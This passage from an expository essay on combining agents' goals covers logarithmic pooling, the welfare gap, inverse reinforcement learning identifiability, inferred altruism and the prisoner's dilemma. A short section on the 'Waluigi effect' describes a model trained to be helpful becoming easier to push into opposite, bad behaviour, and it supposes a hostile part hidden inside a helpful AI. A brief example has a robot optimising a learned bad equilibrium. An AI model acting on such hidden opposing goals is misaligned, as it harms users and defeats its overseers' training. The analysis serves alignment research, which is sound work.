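| Linear pool | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The city is the compromise, since it is both people's second choice. Linear pooling ranks it last, because a random dictator would usually choose the coast or the mountains. It comes first under logarithmic pooling, which heavily penalises the mountains for Fay's low probability and the coast for Gus's.

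### When every member gains

Lee and colleagues then ask whether members benefit from joining a group. They compare an agent's expected utility when the group's distribution determines the outcome with its expected utility when its own distribution does. The difference is the welfare gap:

Δ<sub>i</sub> = E<sub>P</sub>[log P<sub>i</sub>] − E<sub>P<sub>i</sub></sub>[log P<sub>i</sub>]

Here E<sub>P</sub> is the average over outcomes drawn from P, and a positive gap means the member gains. With natural logarithms, Fay and Gus each lose about 0.43 under logarithmic pooling and 0.45 under linear pooling.

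Now suppose that Hana and Ivo both like the coast, but each nearly rules out the other's second choice.

| | Coast | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0.6000 | 0.3999 | 0.0001 |
| Ivo | 0.6000 | 0.0001 | 0.3999 |
| Linear pool | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under logarithmic pooling, they almost always go to the coast, and each gains about 0.07. Under linear pooling, Hana would go to the mountains a fifth of the time, and each of them would lose about 1.66.

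To see why the rules differ, one can rewrite the welfare gap using entropy, H, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

Δ<sub>i</sub> = H(P<sub>i</sub>) − H(P) − KL(P‖P<sub>i</sub>)

The last term is the divergence between the group's distribution and the member's, and it is never negative. A member can therefore gain only if the group's distribution is more concentrated than the member's own. Averaging different distributions spreads them out, so the entropy of the average is higher than the average of the entropies. The linear pool is an average of this kind, so it can't be more concentrated than every member's distribution. At least one member therefore loses unless all the members are identical, in which case nothing changes.

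Two distinct members also cannot both gain under logarithmic pooling if there are only two outcomes. Suppose the only choices are the coast and the mountains, and one person goes to the coast with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.9. The pool gives the coast about 0.79. The first person gains about 0.08, but the second loses about 0.25. If two people have different favourites, both lose, because the pool lies between their distributions and gives each person's favourite less probability than that person did.

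Lee and colleagues prove that when there are three or more outcomes, all the members of a group can gain. This holds for any group size and any weights, as long as no member has all the weight. Their construction resembles Hana and Ivo's case. Every member gives a high probability to one shared outcome and a small probability to a private alternative that the others nearly rule out. Logarithmic pooling removes most of the probability from the private alternatives.

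Some agents can never combine in this way. Lee and colleagues prove that there are groups of any size in which every choice of positive weights leaves at least one member worse off. Fay and Gus are an example. Pooling Fay's distribution with Gus's moves probability from the coast, her favourite, to the mountains, her least favourite. The reverse is true for Gus, so neither of them gains under any positive weights.

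### What log probability has to do with welfare

These results depend on treating the logarithm of a probability as a measure of welfare. Lee and colleagues do this partly because developers train language models to give high log probabilities to the text in their training data. But training adjusts the model to predict fixed text, whereas the welfare gap holds the member's distribution fixed and changes where the outcomes come from. A model that predicts a villain's next line well has done what its training rewards, but this doesn't show that the model benefits when the villain speaks.

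Their other reason comes from active inference, in which agents predict the outcomes that they try to bring about. In his interview with Kulveit, Filan objected that people should change their beliefs when these don't match the world, but should try to change the world when it doesn't match their desires. A weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of 80% need not want it to rain. Kulveit replied that the mathematics is similar in both cases, but accepted that the theory needs something extra to represent preferences. In active inference, this is usually a "fixed prior", a prediction that the system cannot revise. For example, if evolution has fixed the prediction that one's body temperature will be normal, a cold person has to put on a sweater instead of changing the prediction. Lee and colleagues' distributions don't show which probabilities are fixed and which are ordinary beliefs.

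Another of their theorems shows that even the result about two outcomes fails if welfare and probability can differ. Suppose one member has a 90% chance of choosing A but wants B, and another has a 90% chance of choosing B but wants A. Pooling with equal weights gives each outcome a 50% chance. Both members gain, because the chance that each gets what they want rises from 10% to 50%.

The measure also rewards concentration, which makes it hard to accept as an account of welfare. Hana would gain about 0.16 from going to the coast every time, more than twice what she gains from the pool, so by this measure she would be better off never acting on her own distribution. The person who goes to the coast 60% of the time also gains by joining someone who goes 90% of the time. If the outcome were devotion to a cult, a mild follower would gain by joining a zealot. A follower whose distribution already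 matched the cult's would neither gain nor lose, because the measure doesn't depend on what the person was like before. The measure therefore doesn't capture what Kulveit thinks is wrong with cults.

Another problem is that Lee and colleagues take the members' weights as given, even though the weights matter as much here as in Harsanyi's sum. If Fay's weight is above about 0.61, the logarithmic pool puts the coast first, ahead of the city.

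Log probabilities give everyone a common unit, but they don't solve the problem of comparing people. The unit measures how predictable someone's choices are, which can differ from how much they care. A person who orders the same coffee every day out of habit has large differences in log probability between the drinks on the menu, while someone torn between two jobs may have almost none between the jobs, although that decision matters far more. As in Harsanyi's sum, members with larger differences have more influence over the group's ranking.

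### From the whole back to its parts

The underdetermination seen when Ana's group chose Y remains even when we know a group's whole distribution. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of members from two up, any distribution without zeros is the logarithmic pool of that many members, all different from each other and from the whole. We can choose all but one of the members almost freely and then calculate the last so that the pool equals the group's distribution. For example, each of these pairs has the same logarithmic pool as Fay and Gus when the weights are equal.

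| First member | Second member |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
| 0.29, 0.43, 0.29 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.35, 0.53, 0.12 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 |

The first pair disagrees about the coast and the mountains. In the second, one member prefers the city and the other is indifferent. In the third, one member prefers the city and the other prefers the mountains. Someone who knew the group's exact probabilities couldn't tell these pairs apart.

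Lee and colleagues see the result as an advantage, because it fits the idea that a person can have an unlimited number of overlapping desires. They also prove that one can choose some of the parts in advance and add others to recover the whole. But this second result makes it easy to find evidence for almost any theory of what an agent contains. Anyone who suspects that a helpful AI system has a hostile part can write down a hostile distribution, give it a positive weight and calculate other parts that cancel it out.

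One could require every part to gain from belonging to the whole. This rules out some ways of dividing an agent, including into parts that differ only slightly from the whole, but it still doesn't identify a unique set of parts. If Hana and Ivo change in ways that cancel out, the pool stays the same, and both still gain if the changes are small enough.

A member may gain from a group while some of that member's parts lose. The group's distribution stays the same if Hana is replaced with parts that share her weight and pool to her own distribution. Suppose half of her weight goes to a part that gives the coast 0.13 and the city 0.87, and the other half to a part that gives the coast 0.94 and the city 0.06. Both parts almost rule out the mountains. Hana still gains 0.07 from the holiday with Ivo, and the part that prefers the coast gains about 0.03, but the part that prefers the city loses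 about 1.69. Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who fits in well with a productive group but whose desire to sleep does not.

This result is useful for Kulveit's programme because it shows that an arrangement can be good for agents at one level and bad for agents at the level below. The theory can also be applied repeatedly, since a pool can join other pools. But it does not meet all of Kulveit's requirements, because it represents beliefs and goals with a single distribution and does not describe how the whole might change its parts.

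### Opposing parts in language models

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, tends to make it easier to push into the opposite behaviour. They call the desired persona Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after the Nintendo characters.

Suppose developers increase Luigi's weight while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost the same. Unless another part that agrees with Luigi loses weight, parts that oppose Luigi must gain weight to cancel out the change. If Waluigi is the only opposing part, the theory gives a minimum for how much its weight must rise.

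The result is mathematically sound, but it depends mostly on the assumption that behaviour hardly changes. If training changes the model's behaviour enough, the minimum drops to zero and Waluigi's weight need not rise. Lee and colleagues argue that a small change keeps the model within the range where all its parts gain, and that developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is a good reason to expect small changes in some cases, but it is less clear why training would preserve gains for parts that nobody has identified.

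They also prove that deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad behaviour more than strengthening Luigi alone, given the same limit on how much the model can change. The result covers small changes in an idealised model, so developers would need to test it before relying on it.

Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline, which assumes a finite list of outcomes and approximates the effects of small changes. The components of their mathematical model need not correspond to circuits inside a trained network or to anything a person could interpret, and "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are convenient names for them. The theorems apply to any network that has such components at the level of its probabilities, but they can't show that a particular network has them.

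Critics of Kulveit's programme have a similar doubt about whether people are made of agents. One objects that computer scientists like to describe the mind as a collection of agents much more than neuroscientists do, and that the description is not very useful. This critic expects advanced AI systems to have separate components too, but not ones that behave much like agents. Kulveit expects the first AI systems with human-level general abilities to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is.

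Dennett's test is a reasonable way to approach this disagreement. Somebody who saves money all month and gambles it away on payday may be easier to predict as two agents who take turns than as one agent with an odd utility function. Treating them as two agents is worthwhile if it also lets us predict something new, such as what the person would do if paid weekly.

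## Whether members' goals can be learned from behaviour well enough to combine

Weighted sums, voting rules and pools all start from the members' goals, which an observer usually has to infer from what the members do. Some mistakes in these inferences cancel when the goals are added up, but others carry over to the group's inferred goals and can reverse its choice.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

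Researchers usually describe the behaviour as a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations, called states, and a set of actions. If someone takes action a in state s, a transition function gives the probability that they end up in each possible next state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such step, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If R<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub> and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

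G = R<sub>0</sub> + γR<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>R<sub>2</sub> + …

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function R from a policy or a sample of the behaviour it produces.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. They called the main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere, so zero reward is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

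Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the largest possible margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the behaviour gives no evidence that the person's real goal maximises that margin. The method is also poor for comparing members of a group, because it tends to attribute strong preferences to everyone, including people who hardly care.

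### Which ambiguities survive addition

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes that ambiguity about a reward function is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data would serve that purpose equally well. To find Ana's best policy, an observer can use any reward function that leads to it. Adding her reward to Ben's requires knowing more about her reward function, because two reward functions that lead to the same policy for Ana alone may lead to different policies for the group.

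The best-known harmless change is potential shaping. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that γ is 0.9, and that Φ is 5 for a park and 0 everywhere else. Ana's reward for entering the park rises by 4.5 and her reward for leaving it falls by 5. If she leaves one step after entering, the penalty counts for 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when she decides whether to enter, so the two changes cancel. The same happens on any route, however long she stays, leaving only a term set by the value of Φ at her starting point. Her actions don't affect that term, so her best policy doesn't change, and an observer can't tell from her behaviour which of the two reward functions she has.

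Shaping is also harmless in a group's sum. If member i has weight w<sub>i</sub> and shaping function Φ<sub>i</sub>, the extra terms add up to

Σ w<sub>i</sub>(γΦ<sub>i</sub>(s′) − Φ<sub>i</sub>(s)) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ = Σ w<sub>i</sub>Φ<sub>i</sub>

This is another shaping term, so it doesn't change the group's best policy. However, the calculation requires the group and all its members to have the same discount rate. If the group used 0.8 instead of Ana's 0.9, the bonus for entering the park would still be 4.5, but the penalty for leaving would count for only 4. The park would then be worth an extra 0.5 to the group because of the observer's arbitrary choice of Φ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that when people don't discount at a constant rate, their behaviour can't rule out other forms of shaping.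 These may not cancel for the group either.

Multiplying Ben's rewards by 3 doesn't change his best policy, but it can change the group's best policy, just as tripling his utilities changed the group's choice from X to Z.

Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves more than the scale of a member's utilities undetermined. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that such behaviour is consistent with any change to the reward function that keeps the same policies optimal. If Ana always picks X when all three options are available, her utilities for X, Y and Z could be 10, 6 and 0, but they could also be 10, 9 and 0. In the second case the group's unweighted sum is 18 for X and 19 for Y, so the group should choose Y. An observer could learn more by offering Ana gambles or, as many methods do, by looking at how often she picks something other than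 her favourite.

### Strong preferences and consistent choices

These methods assume that people choose better options more often, but not every time. A common version is the Boltzmann model, which for a single choice uses softmax to give option a the probability

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′))

where the sum covers all the options. The number β measures how consistently someone chooses what they prefer. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best option. In longer tasks, the expected return from each action takes the place of R(a).

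If the observer knows β, behaviour in this model determines the reward function R up to shaping and what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. Neither change causes problems when members' rewards are added together, as long as the group acts in the same environment. But behaviour depends only on the product of β and R, so an observer who doesn't know β can't separate them.

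Suppose Jo and Kai have to share a pot of coffee or tea. When choosing for themselves, Jo picks coffee 73% of the time and Kai picks tea 88% of the time. The log odds of picking the preferred drink are about 1 for Jo and about 2 for Kai, and they equal β times the difference in reward between the two drinks.

| | β × difference in reward | Difference if both βs are 1 | Difference if Jo's β is 1 and Kai's is 3 |
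|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | 1 for coffee | 1 for coffee | 1 for coffee |
| Kai | 2 for tea | 2 for tea | 0.67 for tea |
| Sum | | 1 for tea | 0.33 for coffee |

If we assume that Kai and Jo have the same β, which measures how consistently a person chooses what they prefer, the group should make tea. If we assume that Kai's β is three times Jo's, it should make coffee, even though the same behaviour fits both assumptions. Kai may care a lot about tea, or may care only a little but choose carefully. Jo's choices may be less consistent because she is distracted in the mornings.

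More observations of the same kind would give better estimates of 73% and 88%, but would not show which column is right. An observer can compare β for the same person at different times. If Jo's tastes stay the same but all her log odds are half as large in the morning as in the afternoon, her β is also half as large in the morning. This doesn't work between Jo and Kai, because there is no reason to assume they have the same tastes. Saying that Kai's β is three times Jo's requires a common unit for their rewards, so the problem of interpersonal comparison remains.

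An observer who assumes equal βs therefore gives more weight to members who choose more consistently, probably without noticing. If Ben's β is twice Ana's and the assistant's, his inferred utilities will be doubled relative to theirs, which is enough to change the option with the highest total from X to Y.

Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. Tea wins unless Kai's β is more than twice Jo's, so an observer with good reason to think the ratio is below two can recommend tea. If both usually chose tea, the ratio would not matter.

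Another option is a rule that ignores scale. Majority voting needs only each person's ranking, which can be inferred from behaviour under the Boltzmann model. Multiplying people's utilities also ignores scale, but it requires a zero point for each person. Behaviour doesn't reveal that zero point, because adding a constant to all of Kai's rewards would not change what Kai chooses.

### Telling goals from mistakes

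The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but people often repeat the same mistake. An observer then has to infer both what a person wants and how that person goes wrong in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates the two using a planner p, which turns a reward function R into a policy and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is the policy they follow.

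Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so more data would not help. Even then, every reward function fits, because for each one there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy. For example, if a planner p with reward function R fits, so does −p with −R, where −p is the planner that treats any reward function as if it were its negative. Given −R, −p does what p does given R. A person who skilfully pursues what they want therefore behaves just like one who wants the opposite and skilfully avoids getting it.

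The effect on a group can be large. Suppose Ben's and the assistant's utilities are as before, but the observer considers three explanations of Ana's behaviour.

| Explanation of Ana's behaviour | Sum for X | For Y | For Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants what she pursues | 18 | 16 | 10 | X |
| She acts from habit and doesn't care | 8 | 10 | 10 | Y or Z |
| She wants the opposite of what she pursues | −2 | 4 | 10 | Z |

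Reversing Ana's utilities has the same effect as giving her a negative weight. Harsanyi's Pareto condition rules out negative weights, but it doesn't prevent this reversal, because it applies to whatever preferences the observer has attributed to her.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Any program for a pair that fits can be turned into a program for the person's policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. From the policy, a few more instructions produce each of these pairs:

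- a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

So these absurd explanations are almost as short as the shortest one that fits. Simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed pair either, since it adds only two minus signs.

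A sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it must describe the person's biases in detail. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to include how strongly this affects each person and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and within one person over time, so the account would have to be based on one set of judgements.

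The claim about sensible explanations is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. But it would be hard to justify that language without already knowing the explanation. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

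This shows that when we reject the explanation that Ana wants the opposite of what she pursues, we rely on something besides her behaviour and a general preference for simple theories. It gives us no reason to believe that explanation.

### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring goals from behaviour also requires normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they presumably share such assumptions, which an algorithm could also use.

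In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a computer model of agents that can have false beliefs, choose somewhat randomly and give in to temptation. An agent may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. One sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. The model can infer that the first agent failed to foresee the temptation and that the second planned around it.

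In one test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model, which did allow for it, gave a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café. In an experiment with 120 people, participants who had earlier seen the agent choose the café also explained its behaviour mainly as giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

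This supports the model as an account of how people interpret others, but those interpretations may be wrong. The result also depends on which mistakes the researchers allow for. A group deciding where to have lunch could count the two visits to the doughnut shop as evidence of taste or of weakness, and that interpretation could determine where everyone eats. The observer could also treat members unfairly by excusing some people's lapses and taking others' at face value.

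Asking people what they want also requires assumptions, because answering a question is itself behaviour. If Ana systematically defeated her own goals, she might also misreport them, so her answer helps only if the observer assumes that she knows her goals and describes them honestly. This assumption is usually reasonable, but less so if she could gain by lying, as voters sometimes can.

How a person reaches a decision is also evidence of their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two opposite goals. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. If we could see that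 her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, we would conclude that she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, we would conclude that she wants Bob to win. As with Armstrong's robot, this works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm refer to, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

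The distinction between planner and reward also clarifies why a cult's influence is hard to assess. Suppose someone joins a cult and starts serving its leader. One explanation is that they are still rational and their reward function includes serving the leader once they have joined. Another is that their reward function is unchanged and the cult has overridden their ability to act on it. Both predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest counting an influence as an override if it puts a person in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. But this requires deciding which reward function was really theirs. It also oddly implies that failing to make somebody perfectly rational counts as overriding them.

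### What new environments can reveal

Watching people in different environments removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose the observer assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. In Ana's town, turning left at the corner takes her into the park, so shaping can add 4.5 to her reward for turning left and subtract 5 when she leaves the park. If the council moved the entrance so that turning left led to a shop, she would still get the 4.5 but no longer lose the 5, so the original and shaped reward functions would predict different behaviour.

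Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward function determine that function up to a constant, if the agents have different transition probabilities or discount rates and their environments differ in the right way. The result applies to agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random (entropy regularisation), which produces Boltzmann-like behaviour. The two policies can also come from one person in two environments.

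*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for when two environments differ enough to recover the reward from the agents' behaviour, up to a constant. The unknowns are the values that each of the two agents places on each state, so |S| states give 2|S| unknowns. A matrix built from both environments must have rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom for the constant that can always be added to the reward.

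Removing shaping matters if a group will act in a new environment. A reward function that favours turning left may be harmless in the town where the observer learned it but misleading once the entrance has moved. If rewards can depend on the next state, changing the transitions doesn't remove shaping, but the shaping stays harmless in every environment with the same discount rate.

But observing Kai in more environments won't determine β, because doubling all of Kai's rewards and halving β leaves Kai's behaviour unchanged in any environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result avoids this problem only by fixing the size of the bonus for randomness, which plays the role of β. They note that earlier work without such a bonus recovered rewards only up to a constant and a scale. More environments also can't rule out the reversed planner, because a person who skilfully pursues the opposite of what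 they want will behave like someone with the reversed goal in every environment.

Asking people to compare whole sequences of actions, or gambles between them, has the same limits. The answers can reveal more about each person's preferences than everyday choices do, but they don't provide a common unit for measuring different people's preferences.

### Members who are still learning

The discussion so far has assumed that members know what they like and how to get it. But a person trying out film genres may watch several comedies before discovering that they prefer thrillers. A system that took this as evidence that they like comedies would recommend the wrong films. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what can be inferred about people's preferences from their behaviour while they are still learning.

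They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret per step goes to zero over time. Regret is the total reward the learner could have earned by acting optimally from the start, minus the total it did earn. When the learner faces the same choice repeatedly, with no changing states, an observer can do nearly as well by always predicting that the learner's most recent action is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's regret.

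But Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that, in general, nobody can learn the rest of a no-regret learner's preferences. Someone who chooses thrillers every time could value thrillers at 1 and everything else at 0, or could like all genres equally. Their choices have zero regret under both reward functions, so watching them for longer wouldn't show which one is right. Knowing everyone's favourite is enough to hold a vote on first choices, but not to add up utilities, as Ana's possible 6 or 9 for Y showed.

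Their second model is a Boltzmann learner, whose estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. An observer can then recover the full reward function, at least for options that the learner chooses often enough. For repeated choices, the observer records the proportion p(a) of times the learner has chosen each option, takes logarithms, subtracts their average, and divides by β. If Jo chooses coffee 73% of the time in the long run and β is 1, her estimated reward is about 0.5 for coffee and −0.5 for tea. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the total error which, under suitable conditions, grows more slowly than the number of observations, so the average error shrinks. The bound is looser when the learner rarely chooses some options, because there is little evidence about them.

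This extends preference learning to people who start out making mistakes, but it doesn't solve the problem for groups. The observer has to know β to divide by it. If the observer uses half the true β, all the estimated differences will be twice as large, however long they watch. The method also makes each person's rewards add up to a fixed number, which settles the arbitrary constant but not the scale. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, since it requires learners to end up with perfect estimates of the rewards.

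### Members who care about one another

People in a group often act on each other's goals as well as their own. Ana may support Z because she wants Ben to be happy, or oppose it because she dislikes him. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate what a person wants for themselves from how they feel about others. In a group of n members, they assume that member i acts on the reward

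R<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub> × (average of the other members' r)

where r<sub>i</sub> is the member's own, or intrinsic, reward and λ<sub>i</sub> is their altruism. A member with λ = 0 ignores other people, one with λ = 1 cares about the others' average reward as much as their own, and one with λ = −1 wants to harm them to the same degree.

The distinction matters because adding up the rewards that people act on can count some members more than others. Substituting the formula into the sum gives

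Σ R<sub>i</sub> = Σ (1 + average altruism of the members other than k) × r<sub>k</sub>

where the second sum is over each member k. People surrounded by altruists therefore get extra weight. Suppose Lena prefers coffee by 3, Max prefers tea by 2, and they have to share a pot. Their own rewards favour coffee by 1. But if Lena has an altruism of 1 and Max has none, Lena will act as if she preferred coffee by only 1, and adding up the preferences they act on favours tea by 1. Max's preference counts twice because Lena is kind. If everyone has an altruism of −1, all the weights are zero and the sum gives the group no guidance at all.

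Whether to leave out Lena's altruism is a moral question. One could argue that she really wants Max to have tea, and that ignoring this fails to respect her. But to count each person's own interests only once, we need to separate Lena's own interests from her concern for Max.

Watching a single group generally isn't enough to learn its members' goals. Even if the observer knows everyone's altruism, shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous, as it does for one person. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that changing the group can help in the same way as changing the environment, because other people's behaviour affects what each action leads to. If every member appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the observer can recover everyone's altruism exactly and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The behaviour differs enough if the rank is again 2|S| − 1. Meeting this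 condition takes only one extra person and three groups. With groups of two, the observer would watch Ana with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Ana with Carla.

How altruism affects a person's choices depends on who they are with. When Ana is with Ben, she might choose something because she likes it or because he does. If she makes the same choice with Carla, whose tastes differ from Ben's, it is less likely that she was just trying to please Ben.

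The proof makes strong assumptions. Everybody knows the others' intrinsic rewards, and each person's intrinsic reward depends on the state and their own action. The members have reached an equilibrium in which each responds Boltzmann-rationally to the others, all with the same β, which the observer knows. The proof also assumes that each person is equally altruistic towards all companions, though people in a real office might be kind to friends and unkind to rivals.

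Villin and Dimitrakakis also developed methods that work with limited data and tested them on simulated agents. The best one first infers the agents' policies and then computes rewards under which those policies are nearly stable. In random three-player games with four available agents, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. A more direct method had an error of only 0.059 with a single group, but it was less reliable in four-player games.

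They then simulated a small kitchen in which three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. An AI partner used the inferred rewards to help or hinder a chef to any chosen degree. When the best method inferred rewards from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost as if it knew the chefs' true rewards. When an existing method inferred rewards from one pair, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was promoting the wrong goals.

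The simulated agents in these tests followed the equilibrium model, so the tests show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would work for people. The practical method can estimate β instead of taking it as given, but it still assumes that everyone has the same β. If Ana's β is actually twice Ben's, his preferences will look half as strong, relative to hers, as they really are. To explain how much Ana does for Ben, the observer then has to conclude that she is twice as altruistic as she really is.

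## Whether a group's behaviour shows a single goal

An observer who infers every member's goal has to make many assumptions, and then needs a rule for combining the goals. The observer could try to avoid both steps by treating the whole group as one agent and inferring its reward function from its behaviour. This works only if the group behaves as if it has a single goal, but members who each pursue their own goals sensibly can together produce a result that none of them wants.

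### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Nora and Owen share a flat, and each decides every week whether to clean the kitchen. Nora's utility comes first in each cell.

| | Owen cleans | Owen doesn't clean |
|---|---|---|
| Nora cleans | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Nora doesn't clean | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Owen does, Nora is better off not cleaning. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cleans, and 1 instead of 0 if he doesn't. Owen is in the same position, so neither of them cleans, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each have got if both had cleaned.

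No weighted sum of Nora's and Owen's utilities is highest when neither of them cleans, as long as neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. If Nora's weight is w<sub>1</sub> and Owen's is w<sub>2</sub>, the total is w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> when neither cleans and 3(w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>) when both do. Each of the other three outcomes is best for some weights. For example, Owen doing all the cleaning is best if Nora's weight is at least one and a half times his.

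Negative weights would explain the dirty kitchen. With a weight of −1 each, the totals are −6 if both clean, −5 if one does and −2 if neither does. So an observer who assumed the pair was maximising some weighted sum would conclude that it aims to make both members worse off.

Kulveit claims more broadly in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* that the outcomes of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, treated as the actions of one agent, don't in general maximise any utility function. Suppose that Nora and Owen each do what the other did the week before, and that one week Nora forgets to clean. From then on they take turns, and each averages 2.5 a week instead of 3. A single agent maximising a weighted sum of their payoffs would alternate like this only if it were indifferent between Nora cleaning and Owen cleaning. That requires equal weights, and with equal weights it would do better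 to have both of them clean. We could invent a utility function that rewards taking turns for its own sake, but it would be like the desires Dennett made up for the lectern.

Someone who doesn't know Nora and Owen's utilities can't tell them from two people who like a dirty kitchen, because both pairs would produce one. One way to tell is to offer a binding agreement, such as a deposit that anyone who skips a week of cleaning loses. Nora and Owen would sign it, but two people who like the mess would not. Without a test like this, a household robot that learned its goal from the state of the kitchen might try to keep it dirty. Kulveit's essay lists this kind of mistake, learning a bad social equilibrium and then optimising for it, among the ways current approaches to alignment could fail.

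Kulveit's essay is about the parts of one mind, but its conditions for when they resemble a single agent seem to apply to groups too. The parts resemble a single agent if one of them is mainly in control, or if they can bargain or trade, although a bargain may not last. Kulveit also expects more consistency in narrow domains. Someone who exchanges stocks for money is usually fairly consistent, but many people trade money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations. Similarly, a company may know exactly what it will pay for paper, while one department uses a day of an employee's time to save $50 and another spends $500 to save an hour.

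### Whether a population can shop like one person

Economists have studied this question for consumers. A representative consumer is an imaginary person who, given everybody's combined income, would buy what the population buys, whatever the prices. If one exists, economists can study the population's demand without looking at individuals.

The economist William Gorman worked out when this is possible. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) describe his condition in terms of Engel curves, which show how a person's purchases of a good change with income when prices stay the same. Total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if, for each good, everyone's Engel curve is a straight line with the same slope. Suppose Nora spends 10% of any extra income on wine and Owen spends 30%. Moving $100 from her to him raises their combined spending on wine by $20, although prices and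 their total income haven't changed. An observer who treated them as one consumer would think that consumer had come to like wine more.

Blackorby, Russell and Boyce (1978), in *Estimation of Demand Systems Generated by the Gorman Polar Form*, use the name "Gorman polar form" for the preferences that meet the condition. One can write the utility that person i gets from income m<sub>i</sub> at prices p as

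v<sub>i</sub> = (m<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>(p)) / b(p)

Here a<sub>i</sub>(p) is roughly the cost of that person's basic needs, which can differ between people, and b(p) is a price index that everyone shares. If M is total income, adding the utilities gives

Σ v<sub>i</sub> = (M − Σ a<sub>i</sub>(p)) / b(p)

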